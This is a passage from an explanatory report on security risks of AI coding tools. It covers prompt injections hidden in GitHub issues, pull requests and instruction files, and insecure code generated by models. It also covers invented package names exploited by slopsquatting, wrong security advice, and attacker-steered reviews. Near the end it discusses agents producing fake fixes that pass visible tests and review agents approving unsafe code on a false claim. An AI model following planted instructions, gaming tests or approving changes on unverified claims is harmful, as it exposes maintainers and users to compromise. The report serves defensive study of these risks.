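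All 43 attacks hid text in HTML comments. Removing the comments stopped every attack that had succeeded, but it also removes legitimate messages that projects hide there.

### Why laboratory rates are much higher

AIShellJack's planted rule files succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time, and 15 of GitInject's 23 attack combinations worked, but four of the five models in the replay followed none of the injected instructions. This is partly because the replay contained only issues and pull requests, without the instruction files that were so effective in both laboratory studies.

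The attacks also differed in quality. Researchers can test and improve their wording, whereas the census includes careless attempts and attacks whose authors may never have seen a result. Khan's planted title worked every time on the model he tested, but it was written for that workflow. In October 2026, Yang, Hou and colleagues reported in *Trojan Horse* that poisoned repositories tailored to their targets had average success rates above 60%, including against commercial coding agents.

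The models in the replay were also much newer than AIShellJack's, which dated from mid-2025. Projects don't always update their agents, so some may still run models that would have followed more of the attacks.

The replay's design probably lowered its rates too. The model gave only one response per item, so an attack that needed several steps could not get past the first. The imitation tools returned nothing for the model to act on, whereas a real agent that opened a file or ran a test might have gone further. The researchers also wrote their own short instructions for the agents, which may have been safer or less safe than those in the real workflows.

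If the 43 attacks were a random sample, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The figure of one attack in 3.3 million items measures how often people attempt attacks, while the laboratory studies measure how often attempts succeed, so the two don't conflict.

### What the census could not see

Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text in public issues, pull requests, comments and READMEs. They left out visible instructions and any in source code, commit messages or instruction files. Their models may also have missed some attacks before the manual review, and they had no access to private repositories.

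These gaps include the routes used in the best-documented incidents. The flaw in Cline's workflow let an attacker use an issue's title, which anyone can see. The hackerbot-claw attack that Claude Code refused was in an instruction file. The attack aimed at Codex was also in an instruction file, but on a customer's computer rather than on GitHub. The count of 43 attacks is therefore a minimum, and a census of this kind could miss another incident like Cline's.

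## Insecure code, settings and packages recommended without any attacker

The attacks described so far depend on an outsider who gets an AI tool to read their text or code. A tool can also recommend something unsafe in reply to an ordinary request. The maintainer of the booking system might ask for a page that lists available tennis courts, see that it works, and put it online without noticing that it exposes the whole site.

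### A debug setting left on

Flask is a Python framework for building websites. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, asked seven AI tools for small Python programs, and many of the Flask programs they got back switched on debug mode. The first line below does this, and the second is the safe form:

```python
app.run(debug=True)   # unsafe on a public server
app.run(debug=False)  # safe default
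```

Debug mode provides a console in the web browser for inspecting the program's data and running code. This is useful on the developer's own computer, but on a public site it can let a stranger run code on the server.

Some of the tools added a comment telling the developer to turn debug mode off before release. Morkonda and colleagues argue that a tool should instead leave debug mode off and explain in a comment how to turn it on. That seems right, because the site works either way and a busy developer may never read the comment. None of the programs Amazon's CodeWhisperer wrote turned debug mode on, so a tool can avoid this mistake without being asked.

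### Why working code can be unsafe

Language models learn to program largely from public code, which includes many people's mistakes. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, found fairly direct evidence that models repeat these mistakes. They took real projects in which someone had once found a vulnerability, removed code, and asked coding agents to write it again from a description. Security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 copied original code more than any other model.

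The libraries a model uses also affect how secure its code is. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on tasks that included checking the signature on a digital token. Among the programs that worked, 73% of those in Go and 71% of those in C failed the security test, compared with 4% of those in Python. The Python library doesn't decode a token unless the programmer specifies which signing algorithm to accept, so the models almost always specified one.

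Users usually ask for a feature and don't mention security. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, an agent running the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports uploaded archives. The description said to read each entry as YAML, a text format for structured data. The agent chose a parser that creates whatever kinds of program object the uploaded file specifies, which is dangerous when the file comes from a stranger. The agent wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted parser for the same task and passed all the researchers' tests.

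The researchers repeated all 450 tasks on four models with one extra sentence asking for secure code. The share of tasks with code that both worked and passed the security tests rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It rose by 16.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3 and 15.6 for Qwen3.8-Max, but only 1.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Leaving security out of the request therefore explains a good part of the problem, but every model still failed on more than half of the tasks even when asked for secure code.

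An AI tool also lacks the project's threat model, an account of who might attack the software and what it has to protect. The agents did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of attempts both worked and were secure, because careful programming usually includes the necessary checks. The figure was 2.4% when the server had to refuse to contact certain addresses, and 0.7% when it had to withhold information. Both stayed near the bottom even with the extra sentence about security. The booking system's code might not show whether members are allowed to see each other's phone numbers, in which case the tool has to guess unless the maintainer tells it.

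Existing code can also mislead an agent. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code more often when it rebuilt a large part of a project than when it filled in a single function. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a gap can lead an agent back to the original flawed design, but they didn't test this explanation. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines how the security of existing code affects what agents add to it. It notes that many earlier studies tested models directly, without an agent that could explore the project or run its code.

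Finally, a model's knowledge can be out of date. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) cites research by Kharma and colleagues in which models frequently used outdated or insecure practices. A model also has no information about flaws disclosed after its training data ended, unless the tool looks them up.

### How often the code is vulnerable

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot complete C and Python programs in situations where well-known weaknesses are likely. About 40% of the results contained a vulnerability, according to Morkonda and colleagues' summary. This much-cited figure is now mainly of historical interest because Copilot has changed completely since then. Later studies also chose tasks where a mistake is likely, so their vulnerability rates don't apply to all the code a tool writes.

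Newer studies confirm flaws in very different ways. Morkonda and colleagues judged the code without running it, as did Flood (2026) in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, a report from the security company IOActive. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran the code and attacked it, and so did Wu and colleagues.

| Study | Models and prompts | Method of confirming flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
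| Morkonda and colleagues, May 2026 | 7 tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3; 81 Python prompts | A scanner for six types of weakness and GPT-4o for six others, then a manual check of the findings | 73% to 90% of each tool's programs had at least one weakness |
| Flood, May 2026 | 27 models and tools, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6; 730 prompts | 72 automatic detectors | 31.6% of 19,710 answers were fully vulnerable |
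| Santos de Moura and colleagues, October 2026 | 32 models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro; 119 short tasks, 100 attempts each | Functional tests and a simulated attack on the running program | 13% to 28% of attempts by the newest flagship models worked but were insecure |
| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | 6 agents, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; 450 tasks in real projects | Functional tests and a simulated attack on the running program | 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks worked, but only 16.4% to 25.1% worked and were secure |

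Morkonda and colleagues found 995 weaknesses in 567 programs. Of these weaknesses, 38.3% were exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) and 21.1% were poorly protected credentials (CWE-522). Debug mode accounted for 69% of the CWE-200 findings, or about a quarter of all the weaknesses. Most of the other CWE-200 findings were error messages that revealed how the program worked.

The credential problems included passwords stored as plain text and passwords protected with SHA-256, which is too fast to protect them well because an attacker can test guesses quickly. The paper rates about 98% of all the weaknesses as high or critical. But it assigns severity by type of weakness, and 11 of the 12 types in its search already had one of those ratings, so this figure is weak evidence of how serious the individual flaws were.

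Flood's report is more useful for settings, which most studies leave out. The detectors flagged 97.8% of Dockerfiles, which describe how to package a program with everything it needs to run. They also flagged 71.8% of the files for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers and databases. These files would often have exposed a database to the internet, set a weak password or turned off encryption.

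The report's exact figures may be unreliable. It gives the average security score as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8% in different places, and the fully vulnerable share as both 31.6% and 34.3%. It also ranks StarCoder2, a small open model, above GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, possibly because the detectors don't check whether code works, so a short or incomplete answer may contain less for them to flag.

Flood also had each of 20 models answer the same prompts five times. In 13.8% of the individual tests, a model wrote fully secure code in one run and fully vulnerable code in another. So a developer who gets safe code from a tool can't assume that a colleague will too, even with the same prompt.

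Both studies that attacked running code tested GPT-5.6 Sol, with very different results. It produced working but insecure code in 13% of its attempts at short functions and about 64% of its attempts in real projects. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. For the real-project study, Wu and colleagues tested the agent on code that had once been faulty, and they favoured public vulnerabilities with longer fixes in larger projects. The 64% therefore measures how agents handle work in which programmers have already made a security mistake, and it would be a bad estimate for a routine change to a web page.

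Newer models write safer code. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared three generations of models from each of seven companies, and every company's newest flagship produced more code that was both working and secure than its oldest. The share of OpenAI's attempts that worked but were insecure fell by 17.5 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's share barely changed between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer Gemini wrote secure code much more often, but it also wrote working code more often (94% of attempts, up from 69%), which offset the gain.

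Newer models still make some mistakes almost as often as older ones. Most models, old and new, wrote code that logs outside text without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. An upgrade can also bring back old mistakes. The small model GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses that caused the most trouble.

### What scanners miscount

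A static scanner searches code for risky patterns without running it, so it misses flaws that don't match those patterns. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test on code from GitHub Copilot in which the scanner CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people who read the same code found it in 73.84%. In Morkonda and colleagues' study, CodeQL found no instances of six of the 12 weaknesses, so they used GPT-4o for those. Of the study's 995 findings, 436 came from GPT-4o and would have been missed with CodeQL alone.

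Scanners and models can also raise false alarms. In discussing SQL injection, Morkonda and colleagues criticise some programs that used parameterised queries, the standard fix, because the programs did not also check the input. Some of the 51 SQL injection findings may therefore be harmless.

A program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, so a scanner will count it as secure. This is the main reason for testing function and security together. But running the code can also miss vulnerabilities, because the researchers try only the attacks they have prepared. A program that resists the attack on its file import may still store passwords badly, so "secure" in these two studies means secure against one known problem.

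### Packages that do not exist

Most Python developers get packages from PyPI, a registry like npm. A model sometimes recommends a package it has made up, because it can produce a plausible name as easily as a real one. Installation fails if nobody has registered the name, but if an attacker has published a package under it, the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

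The attack requires little skill. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) explains that an attacker can ask models ordinary programming questions, see which package names they invent, and register one before a developer gets the same answer. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a new user's first upload.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often invented package names appeared in 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. Churilov reports that invented names accounted for 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned and 21.7% of those that open models mentioned. The models invented 205,474 different names in total.

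Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026:

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The best commercial model of 2024 had a rate of 3.59%, so commercial models have improved little since then. DeepSeek, the one open model in the group, now does about as well as the others. Smaller open models may still be much worse, but Churilov didn't test them. He also didn't test agents that look packages up before recommending them, and these lookups could reduce the rate considerably.

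These figures are about a fifth lower than in earlier versions of the paper. A Python package can have one name on PyPI and another in the code that uses it, and Churilov at first counted some correct uses of the second name as invented packages. The earlier versions also relied on old lists of packages, but for the November 2026 version Churilov checked every name against the live registries.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once. But the registries' rules make some of the names unusable. The security company Socket reviewed 18 npm names from an earlier version of this list and found that six could not be exploited.

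Attackers don't seem to be registering many of these names. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 had been registered about six months later. One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed, and at least two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the rest, some of which may be harmless, since researchers and defenders sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them. The list of 104 names was accidentally public for most of that time. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the study could have detected only a large effect.

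The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had removed. These packages once existed, so they are not strictly invented. On npm, placeholders now occupy 13 of the names.

Churilov did not check whether anyone installed a malicious package on a model's advice. In the PromptMink campaign, attackers apparently designed packages to attract coding assistants rather than registering names that models had invented.

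Checking that a package exists catches only some wrong names. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half of the wrong package names they produced already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI.

### Unsafe versions of real packages

An assistant can recommend a real, reputable package but an unsafe version of it. Suppose it tells the booking system's maintainer to install version 2.1 of an email package, which was current when the model's training data ended. If the package's developers have since released 2.2 to fix a security flaw in 2.1, she'll install the vulnerable version.

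Flood found that models often gave the opposite advice, writing dependency lists that accept any version of a package or always take the latest one. A project with such a list could have automatically picked up the malicious versions of Nx in the hours before anyone removed them. It is safer to name an exact version known to be good and update it deliberately.

The evidence on how often this happens is limited. Flood's detectors flagged 90.7% of the JSON files and 66.7% of the XML files in the study, most of which were dependency lists. But each percentage is based on only 54 files, from two prompts given to each of the 27 models and tools. The detectors also counted other problems, such as dangerous installation scripts, and the report doesn't give a separate count of findings about versions.

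A model can also recommend a real package but specify a version that was never released. This is less dangerous than recommending an invented package, because only someone with publishing rights to the package can add a version. Usually the installation fails. Neither Flood nor Churilov measured how often models recommend versions that are missing or have a known vulnerability.

### Is AI-written code worse than human code?

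Livshits writes that recent studies consistently find more security problems in AI-written code than in human code. The four studies in the table of vulnerability rates can't confirm this, because none gave the same tasks to human programmers. The secure reference solutions in Wu and colleagues' tasks can't serve as a human baseline, because each is the code after someone had found and fixed the vulnerability. The original code can't either, because it fails the security tests by design.

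Some older research does compare models with human programmers. Livshits describes a study by Chong and colleagues that compared C programs written by GPT-4o with human programs for the same problems. A static scanner found 11.2% more security issues in the model's solutions to programming puzzles and 7.1% more in its implementations of standard algorithms. These differences are fairly small, given how much scanners miss. Morkonda and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Asare and colleagues, which found that models and people did about equally well on security overall.

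Two other experiments in Morkonda and colleagues' summary compared developers with and without an AI assistant. This is closer to how people use the tools, because a developer can correct a bad suggestion or accept it too readily. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant were more likely to write insecure code. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, these participants were also more confident that their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference, but their tasks involved only low-level C programming.

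I don't think these results show whether AI code is generally worse than human code, because they disagree with each other and come from older models than the ones developers use now. There is much better evidence that AI tools often write vulnerable code on tasks where vulnerabilities are possible. That would be a problem even if people were no better, because a tool that makes mistakes as often as people do but writes far more code will produce more vulnerabilities.

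Published vulnerabilities would be better evidence of real harm, but they are hard to trace to AI tools. Details of who or what wrote the faulty line are usually missing from CVE records, and developers can switch off the traces that agents leave. Wu and colleagues cite reports of agent-written software that stored secret keys as plain text or had broken login checks, and say that attackers exploited some of it. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite research that found flawed AI-written code in public GitHub projects. Neither paper gives a count of the CVEs that came from such code. Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret without knowing how much of the affected projects' code was written by AI tools.

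## Security answers, fixes and reviews that are wrong

Most of the insecure code described so far came from requests that didn't mention security. Developers also ask AI tools about security directly, such as whether some code is safe or how to fix a reported flaw. These questions direct the model to the problem, and the answers are often good. But a wrong answer can do more harm than a flaw in ordinary code, because a developer who has already asked about security may not look any further.

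### One flaw and five kinds of mistake

Suppose the booking system has a page where members download club documents. The page takes a file name from the web address and opens that file in the documents folder. A visitor could supply a name that leads out of the folder and read the system's settings, including the database password. This is called path traversal (CWE-22). The maintainer asks an assistant to fix it, and the assistant writes the first function below. The second function is correct.

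```python
from pathlib import Path

BASE = Path("/srv/club/files").resolve()

# Passes the tests but leaves part of the flaw
def read_document_flawed(name):
    path = (BASE / name).resolve()
    if not str(path).startswith(str(BASE)):
        raise PermissionError("Not allowed")
    return path.read_bytes()

# Keeps every request inside the documents folder
def read_document(name):
    path = (BASE / name).resolve()
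    if not path.is_relative_to(BASE):
        raise PermissionError("Not allowed")
    return path.read_bytes()
```

Both functions work out the file's full location. The first then checks whether that location, as plain text, starts with the location of the documents folder. It passes both of the project's tests, opening an ordinary document and refusing to open the settings file.

But the server also has a folder called `files-private`, where the committee keeps its papers. Its location starts with the same characters, so the first function would open anything in it. The second function compares whole folder names and refuses. (It still doesn't check who is asking. If only the treasurer may read some of the documents, the page needs a separate check for that.)

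The first function is an incomplete fix. An assistant could make several other mistakes about the same page:

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong explanation | The assistant explains that the page is safe because the site uses an encrypted connection |
| Incomplete fix | The new check leaves the neighbouring folder open |
| Fix that adds a new flaw | The new code blocks the request but prints the server's settings in the error message |
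| Missed flaw | A review of the original page reports no problem |
| False alarm | A review of the correct function reports path traversal |

A false alarm mostly wastes time, while a missed flaw leaves the code as vulnerable as it was. An incomplete fix can be worse than no fix, because the maintainer will probably close the issue and stop looking.

### Wrong explanations

*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models understand software security. The models were GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and small versions of the open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions, explaining flaws in code, assessing the threats to a web application and completing projects from a university course.

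The researchers listed 51 misconceptions from the answers that scored 60% or less. One was that encrypting a connection, as HTTPS does, prevents serialization flaws. Serialization turns an object in a program's memory into data that the program can store or send, and the receiving program rebuilds the object from that data. An attacker can send data that makes the receiving program build something harmful. HTTPS stops other people from reading or changing the data on the way, but here the attacker is the sender, so the server decrypts the harmful data and rebuilds the object from it.

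The fix has to be in the receiving program, which should accept only plain values or a short list of expected types. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the archive import that Kimi K3 wrote had this kind of flaw, and encrypting the connection would not have fixed it.

Some models also gave a wrong fix for a flaw that lets a user get someone else's record by changing the number in a request. In the booking system, this could let one member see another's bookings. The models proposed accepting only POST requests, the type that web forms usually send. But anyone can send a POST request, so the server has to check whether the booking belongs to the member who is asking. Mistakes like these are easy to believe because HTTPS and POST requests are useful parts of a secure website, even though they don't solve these problems.

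On a single attempt, the models correctly answered between 70% and 89% of the multiple-choice questions about basic facts. When GPT-5 mini had to identify the flaws in 100 pieces of vulnerable code, its average score was 4.90 out of 5 if the question said that the code had a flaw, but 4.08 if the question asked whether there was one. The other models' scores changed much less. A maintainer who wants to know whether her code is safe will usually ask the second kind of question.

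Siddiq and colleagues conclude that models do worse on tasks that require more judgement. This was true of Llama 3.1, which scored less than 50 out of 100 for its threat assessments, but GPT-5 mini scored 92.8 on the same task. The scores are fairly rough, since two people who graded the same explanations agreed only moderately. None of the five models tested was its maker's most capable, so stronger models may make these mistakes less often.

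### Flaws that the user did not ask about

A developer who asks about one problem may paste in code that also has a security flaw. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs consider security?*, tested whether Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 would warn about such flaws, using 300 questions containing vulnerable code from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. The models warned about the flaws in only 12.6% to 40% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

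In one question, a developer asked how to remove stray characters from a list of web addresses. The developer's code also turned off website certificate checks, which could let an attacker on the network impersonate the sites. All three models explained how to remove the characters, but none mentioned the disabled checks, so the developer would have had a working program and no reason to revisit that line.

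These models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. When the models did give a warning, it usually covered the cause and the fix in more detail than the Stack Overflow answers did.

### The same test, a year later

In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) tested models that had clear instructions to look for flaws. The code came from DevGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that developers shared. The researchers ran four scanners on 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code, selected the files with the most relevant warnings and checked those warnings by hand. They then asked models to find and fix the flaws in each file, in October 2024 and again in September 2025.

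| Model | Date of test | Flaws found | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2024 | 18 of 32 (56%) | 17 of 32 (53%) |
| GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | 46 of 56 (82%) | 42 of 56 (75%) |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 44 of 56 (79%) | 44 of 56 (79%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 45 of 56 (80%) | 43 of 56 (77%) |

GPT-4o found 16 of the 28 flaws that appeared in both tests, and the newer models found between 21 and 23, so the second test's extra files don't explain the improvement. The second test left out four of the 32 items that the first had counted as flaws. One was a harmless line that GPT-4o had rightly ignored, which the first test scored as a miss.

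A more serious problem is that an early version of the paper and its data were online between the two tests. Belozerov and colleagues acknowledge that the newer models may therefore have seen some of the answers in training. The improvement is probably real, given how much models improved on other tasks that year, but its size is uncertain.

The detailed results show that a model can report a flaw without fixing it. GPT-4.1 reported five flaws that were still present in its corrected code. Four were buffer errors, in which a program can write beyond the memory set aside for some data. In one file, GPT-5 fixed a flaw without reporting it. That made the code safer, but a developer who read only the explanation wouldn't know the flaw had existed.

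Some of the fixes the study counted as successful may also be incomplete. One program used an old C function to set up random numbers that are too predictable for secrets such as encryption keys. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 replaced it with the Mersenne Twister, a generator that is fine for a game or a simulation, but anyone who sees enough of its output can predict the rest. If the booking system used it for reset codes, it would still have the weakness that CWE-338 describes. GPT-5 deleted the old function because nothing in the code used the random numbers.

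Of the 56 flaws, 25 were in code users had pasted into the conversation and 31 were in code ChatGPT had written. The paper concludes that the two kinds of code are about equally likely to contain vulnerabilities, but the counts don't establish this because they don't account for how much code came from each source. The results for ChatGPT's code are also limited to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models it used when the developers had these conversations.

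### What AI reviews miss and what they wrongly report

The three models of September 2025 each missed about one in five of the 56 flaws, and all three missed the same six. If their misses had been independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all three would have been less than one. Asking a second model for its opinion is therefore a weaker check than it might seem. One of the six was only unnecessary code, but two were path traversal flaws, the same weakness as in the club's download page. Three of the four scanners had found both. Sajadi and colleagues also found that the older models were less likely to warn about unsafe file paths than about several other weaknesses.

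The true share of missed flaws may be higher, because the study counted only flaws that a scanner had flagged, and scanners miss many weaknesses.

The models also raised false alarms. One file contained a single line that wrote a fixed message to an error log, which is harmless. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each reported four types of weakness in it, and GPT-4.1 reported three problems. In another file, the models rewrote a function that was already safe. Claude Opus 4.1 added unnecessary checks even though it had correctly judged the original safe.

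Belozerov and colleagues attribute the false alarms to sycophancy, the tendency of models to give users the answer they seem to want. They probably encouraged it by writing in their prompt that the model "must find security issues". With a neutral question, the model might have raised fewer false alarms, but it might also have missed more flaws.

The models reported more problems than the scanners in every file, but the researchers didn't check these extra reports, so the rate of false alarms can't be calculated from the study. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, a plain-language article about the study, compares AI to "a very sensitive alarm" that may catch real smoke but may also ring when there is no fire. It explains that checking the scanners' warnings by hand was already the main bottleneck.

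*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Steenhoek and colleagues in which 17 professional developers used an AI security tool on their own companies' code. Only 18% of its alerts and 25% of its proposed fixes were useful without significant problems. The tool relied on GPT-4 and an older model, so a tool using current models would probably do better.

The quality of reports that outsiders send to open-source projects varies widely. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how well language models find and fix vulnerabilities, compares two projects that receive reports written with AI. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed about 5% of the reports they received in 2025, while the figure for wolfSSL, an encryption library, was 97%. The curl maintainer who complained about invalid reports in 2025 described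 many good ones in 2026.

None of these figures measures how well a review agent does on ordinary pull requests. Most of those contain no vulnerability, so even a fairly accurate reviewer may raise mostly false alarms when nobody is trying to mislead it, as the classifier in Nakibly and Babo's census did. Maintainers might then ignore its warnings, including the real ones.

### Fake fixes

A fake fix is a patch that passes the visible tests but leaves the vulnerability in place, like the first function for the download page. People write fake fixes too, for example by hard-coding the answer that a test checks for. An AI tool that can run the tests may be especially prone to this, because it can keep changing the code until they pass.

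Biolo and colleagues, a team based mainly at the University of Trento, designed an experiment to measure how often this happens. Participants repair vulnerable Python programs and can run the visible tests as often as they like. When a participant submits a patch, the researchers also run hidden "ghost tests" that attack the same weakness in other ways. For the download page, a ghost test might request a file from the private folder. The researchers first check that correct patches pass the ghost tests and the vulnerable code fails them.

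In the pilot study, published in June 2026, eight PhD students each repaired two programs by hand and two with help from GPT-4o mini. They had 20 minutes for each program.

| Result | By hand | With GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the visible functional tests | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Passed all the security tests | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Fake fixes | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Ran out of time | 5 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

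The researchers expected more fake fixes from people using the model, but the only two came from people working by hand. Two cases are far too few to show whether the model affects the number of fake fixes, because both would come from the manual group about a quarter of the time even if it made no difference. People who used the model were slightly faster on average (13.8 minutes instead of 15.6), although more of them ran out of time.

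The students' comments are more informative. Some noticed that changing one line could make the visible tests pass, and were unsure whether their patches were correct. In the planned main study, 60 freelance developers will have 30 minutes for each program and a choice of models that includes GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Patches that models and agents write themselves

In the Trento experiment, a person decides what to submit, but a coding agent can write and submit a patch by itself, so the tests may be the only check before a maintainer sees it. Many measurements of agents use SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues in which a patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. Biolo and colleagues cite an analysis that found 31% of passing patches had benefited from weak tests.

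A patch that passes the tests may also introduce new flaws. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee examined patches for more than 20,000 SWE-bench issues. According to Biolo and colleagues' summary of the study, Llama 3.3, working without an agent's tools, introduced about nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers did. Functional tests were unlikely to catch them. Llama 3.3 is an older open model, so this ratio may be much too high for current coding agents.

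Tests that repeat the original attack are stricter because a patch has to stop it. In a 2025 benchmark called VulnRepairEval, the best of twelve models fixed only 21.7% of 23 known vulnerabilities in Python software. Newer models do much better on a different benchmark of real vulnerabilities, where Lbath and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84% and the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%. The benchmarks differ too much for an exact measure of the improvement.

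By October 2025, open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from Google's CodeMender agent. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service that writes patches for its partners, reports that partners later withdrew only 0.53% of its fixes. These results are encouraging, but a low withdrawal rate is weak evidence that few of the fixes are fake, because developers usually withdraw a patch when it breaks something, and a fake fix leaves the software working normally.

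Human fixes can also be incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which did not completely remove the vulnerability. There is no comparable figure for patches by current agents, since few reports count how many of those patches prove correct. Lbath and colleagues found that patching and checking patches were the least measured parts of the field, and that much of the evidence came from the companies that build the agents.

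### How carefully developers check the answers

A wrong answer does little harm if the developer notices the mistake. The best-known evidence that many don't is an experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident in it. Among the 47 participants, those with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. The assistant used an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, so the experiment tested an earlier generation of these tools.

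Later research suggests that this trust has continued with newer models. Biolo and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which 76 participants used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had altered to recommend MD5, an outdated function that is no longer safe for protecting passwords. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame participants' reliance on its advice. In another study, Klemmer and colleagues found that developers rarely treated a model's output as potentially insecure.

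Developers may also pay little attention to good advice. Sajadi and colleagues found 102 conversations in the DevGPT collection that discussed software security. ChatGPT raised the subject first in 69 of them, and the user discussed it further in only 14 of those. Some of the other users may have followed the advice without replying, and people who publish their conversations may not be typical. More than half of ChatGPT's unprompted remarks were also too general to act on.

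Trusting the assistant is sometimes justified. In an experiment with 25 participants by Asare and colleagues, GitHub Copilot improved security on the harder of two programming problems. But people tend to rely on advice most when they are least able to judge it. The Trento students said they knew little about the database systems and vulnerabilities in their tasks, so they trusted the assistant and did little to verify its output.

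### Why models can still be good at finding vulnerabilities

In 2026 there was also strong evidence that AI agents can find serious vulnerabilities in real software. A survey by Lbath and colleagues reports that independent security firms assessed 1,752 findings by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners, and confirmed 90.6% of them. Some were in code that experts had examined for years. In October 2026, 94.5% of the reports that an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro made about one company's code proved true. The survey has not yet been peer reviewed, and AI agents did much of the collecting and scoring of its evidence, although two of its authors reviewed the results.

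These successes are compatible with the failures above, partly because the studies measure different things:

precision = real flaws reported / all flaws reported

recall = real flaws reported / all real flaws in the code

The 90.6% for Mythos Preview is precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. Precision doesn't depend on how many flaws an agent misses, and Lbath and colleagues use it because nobody knows that number for real software. The figure of about 80% in Belozerov and colleagues' study is recall, the share of already known flaws that the models found. The researchers couldn't calculate precision because they didn't check the models' extra reports.

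An agent that searches for vulnerabilities can also build an attack, run it and discard any suspected flaw it can't confirm. The models in Belozerov and colleagues' study received one file and one prompt, gave one answer and couldn't run anything. Testing with a working attack is very effective at preventing false alarms, but it doesn't help find flaws the agent overlooked.

Some flaws are much easier to prove than others. A memory error may crash the program, and an agent can detect the crash without knowing what the program is for. If a booking system shows a member's phone number to the wrong people, the program keeps running, so an agent that lacks the project's threat model may not notice the flaw.

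The models differ too. Mythos Preview was among the most capable models of its time, whereas many of the studies of wrong advice used small models or models that are now more than a year old. Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a model that is good at finding flaws can still write insecure code. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed more than 80% of the vulnerabilities in one benchmark, yet in Wu and colleagues' tests it wrote working but insecure code for well over half of the features it had to rebuild. The model's task in the benchmark was to fix a vulnerability, but in the tests it had to notice the danger while rebuilding a feature.

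A maintainer can therefore give a lot of weight to a report from one of these agents if it comes with a working proof. A review that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, even from the same agent, because high precision doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the agent missed.

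## Security advice distorted by an attacker

Manipulated (or steered) advice occurs when an outsider causes an AI tool to recommend something unsafe or approve unsafe code. The "Rules File Backdoor" was an early demonstration.

Suppose a stranger sends the booking project a pull request that removes a check from its download page. In the description, the stranger falsely claims that another part of the system already does this check. The review agent accepts the claim and approves the change.

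The description in this example contains a lie about the code but no instruction. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls this contextual-bias injection and distinguishes it from prompt injection. A filter for planted commands would find nothing here. A rule that untrusted content may not lead an agent away from its task wouldn't help either, because the agent is still reviewing the code. Other attacks on advice do use instructions, including GitInject's attacks on the judgement of review agents.

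### Why it is hard to notice

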